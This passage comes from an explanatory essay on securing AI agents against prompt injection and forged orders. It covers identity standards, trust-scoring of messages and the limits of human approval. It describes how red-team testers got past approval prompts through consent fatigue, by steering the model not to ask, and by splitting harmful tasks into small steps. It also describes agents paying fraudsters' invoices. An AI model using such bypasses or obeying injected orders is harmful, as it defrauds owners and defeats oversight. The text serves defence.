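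That month NIST also published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project to test existing standards on agents. Several of these standards could help the payments agent check a request:

| Standard | What it provides | What the payments agent could verify |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Cryptographic identities for running programs | The message came from the bookkeeping agent |
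| OpenID Connect | Proof of who a user is | The finance director had signed in |
| OAuth | Tokens that grant permissions | The bookkeeping agent may request payments |
| Next Generation Access Control | Detailed rules on who may do what | The payment is within the agent's limits |

The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, already relies on OAuth for permissions.

OAuth comes closest to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because a token can represent a permission that one party has given another. A company could issue a token for a single payment of a fixed amount to a named account, which would be good evidence that a principal wanted that payment. But someone would have to approve every token. A broader token for paying invoices in general would avoid that work, but it would also authorise paying the fraudster's invoice.

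Booth and colleagues leave open how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to record that it acts on someone's behalf, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can predict what it will need to do. They also propose tracking where prompts and data come from, which identity standards alone do not do.

The project will begin with agents inside companies and will not at first cover outside agents from untrusted sources, which leaves out cases like Bankr's. The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk on the next steps.

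### Scoring messages for trustworthiness

An agent can also judge a message by its content. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) score messages between agents for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. They found that a model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, follows different patterns depending on which criterion a message fails. They trained a simple classifier for each criterion to recognize its pattern.

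Their system blocks a message if any of its six scores passes a threshold. To set each threshold, the researchers balance the bad messages it catches against the good ones it blocks. If *T* is the share of bad messages that the system flags and *F* is the share of good messages that it flags by mistake, their formula simplifies to

2(*T* − *F*).

The system uses the threshold that scores highest at separating bad messages from good ones. A threshold that flags 90% of bad messages and 10% of good ones scores 1.6, while one that flags everything scores 0. The system also records each agent's violations so that it can restrict an agent that repeatedly sends bad messages.

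He and colleagues report that scoring messages this way makes groups of agents more robust against malicious ones. It could help with false claims, which signatures and permissions do not address. But none of the six scores measures whether the sender is authorised to give an order. "Pay invoice 4471 today" is clear, relevant and grammatical whether it came from the finance director or a fraudster.

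An attacker can also exploit a record of good behavior, as in the experiments by Abedini and colleagues. Scores based on past behavior are therefore better suited to deciding which claims to check than to granting permissions.

### When human approval helps

CaMeL, CapLite and many ordinary products ask a person when the software cannot settle a question. But in a year of attacks on working agents, Microsoft's testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other kind of failure. They got past it in several ways:

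- They took advantage of people who had seen so many requests that they approved them out of habit, which Microsoft calls consent fatigue.
- Where the model decided when to ask, they influenced that decision so that it did not ask.
- They divided a harmful task into steps that each seemed too minor to review.

In several tests, an attack that began with an outsider's text caused serious harm without anyone having to approve an action. Microsoft does not report how often people accepted harmful requests, so its findings show that approval often fails as a safeguard but not how much protection it gives on average.

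The protection from human approval depends heavily on what share of harmful requests the owner approves. Suppose, hypothetically, that outsiders get an agent to propose 100 harmful payments. An owner who approves 90 of them out of habit prevents only 10, while an owner who receives few requests, checks them and approves only 10 prevents 90. Adding more requests can therefore make an agent less safe, because each one may catch another harmful action but makes the owner less attentive to all of them. Debenedetti and colleagues list fatigue from repeated requests among CaMeL's limitations.

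The content of the approval request matters too. "Pay the plumber's invoice?" is almost useless, because the owner has just asked for that. A better request would be "Pay $480 to an account you have never used? The account number comes from today's email and differs from the one saved for the plumber." The owner then knows what is unusual and can call the plumber on a phone number from an earlier bill.

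CaMeL's provenance records could supply these details automatically. Microsoft similarly recommends that software generate the approval request from the action the agent is about to take, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's own description of it. It also recommends splitting combined actions into separate requests, using fixed rules to decide when to ask for approval, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are harmful or hard to reverse.

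Asking for approval is therefore most useful when it is rare, when the action would be hard to undo, and when the person knows something the agent does not. An owner can usually say whether they meant to pay a new supplier, but is less likely to know whether a line of code is dangerous or a convincing invoice is genuine. A financial controller asked to approve the fake $88,000 invoice might have said yes.

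Human approval also works only if a person can see the action and has the authority to decide on it. The employee in the EchoLeak attack saw no action to approve, and Grok's wallet had no clear owner to ask.

### Whether the problem can be removed

In the December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concluded that prompt injection may never be eliminated. He advised developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, and cited CaMeL as one of the first major designs of this kind. He also recommended logging enough to notice failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts, and warned against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely.

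David C likes the rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to tools the stranger could not use. CaMeL applies a version of the rule to its reader, which has no tools, while its planner keeps the owner's privileges.

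CaMeL's designers had also not expected to make the model reliable, so they restricted what it can do when it fails. They wrote that prompt injection is "not fully solved", but that their design offers strong guarantees against unintended actions.

Other designers accept the same trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Such a design can work for an agent that only pays known suppliers, but it would be much less suitable for an assistant meant to handle whatever arrives in its owner's mailbox. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.
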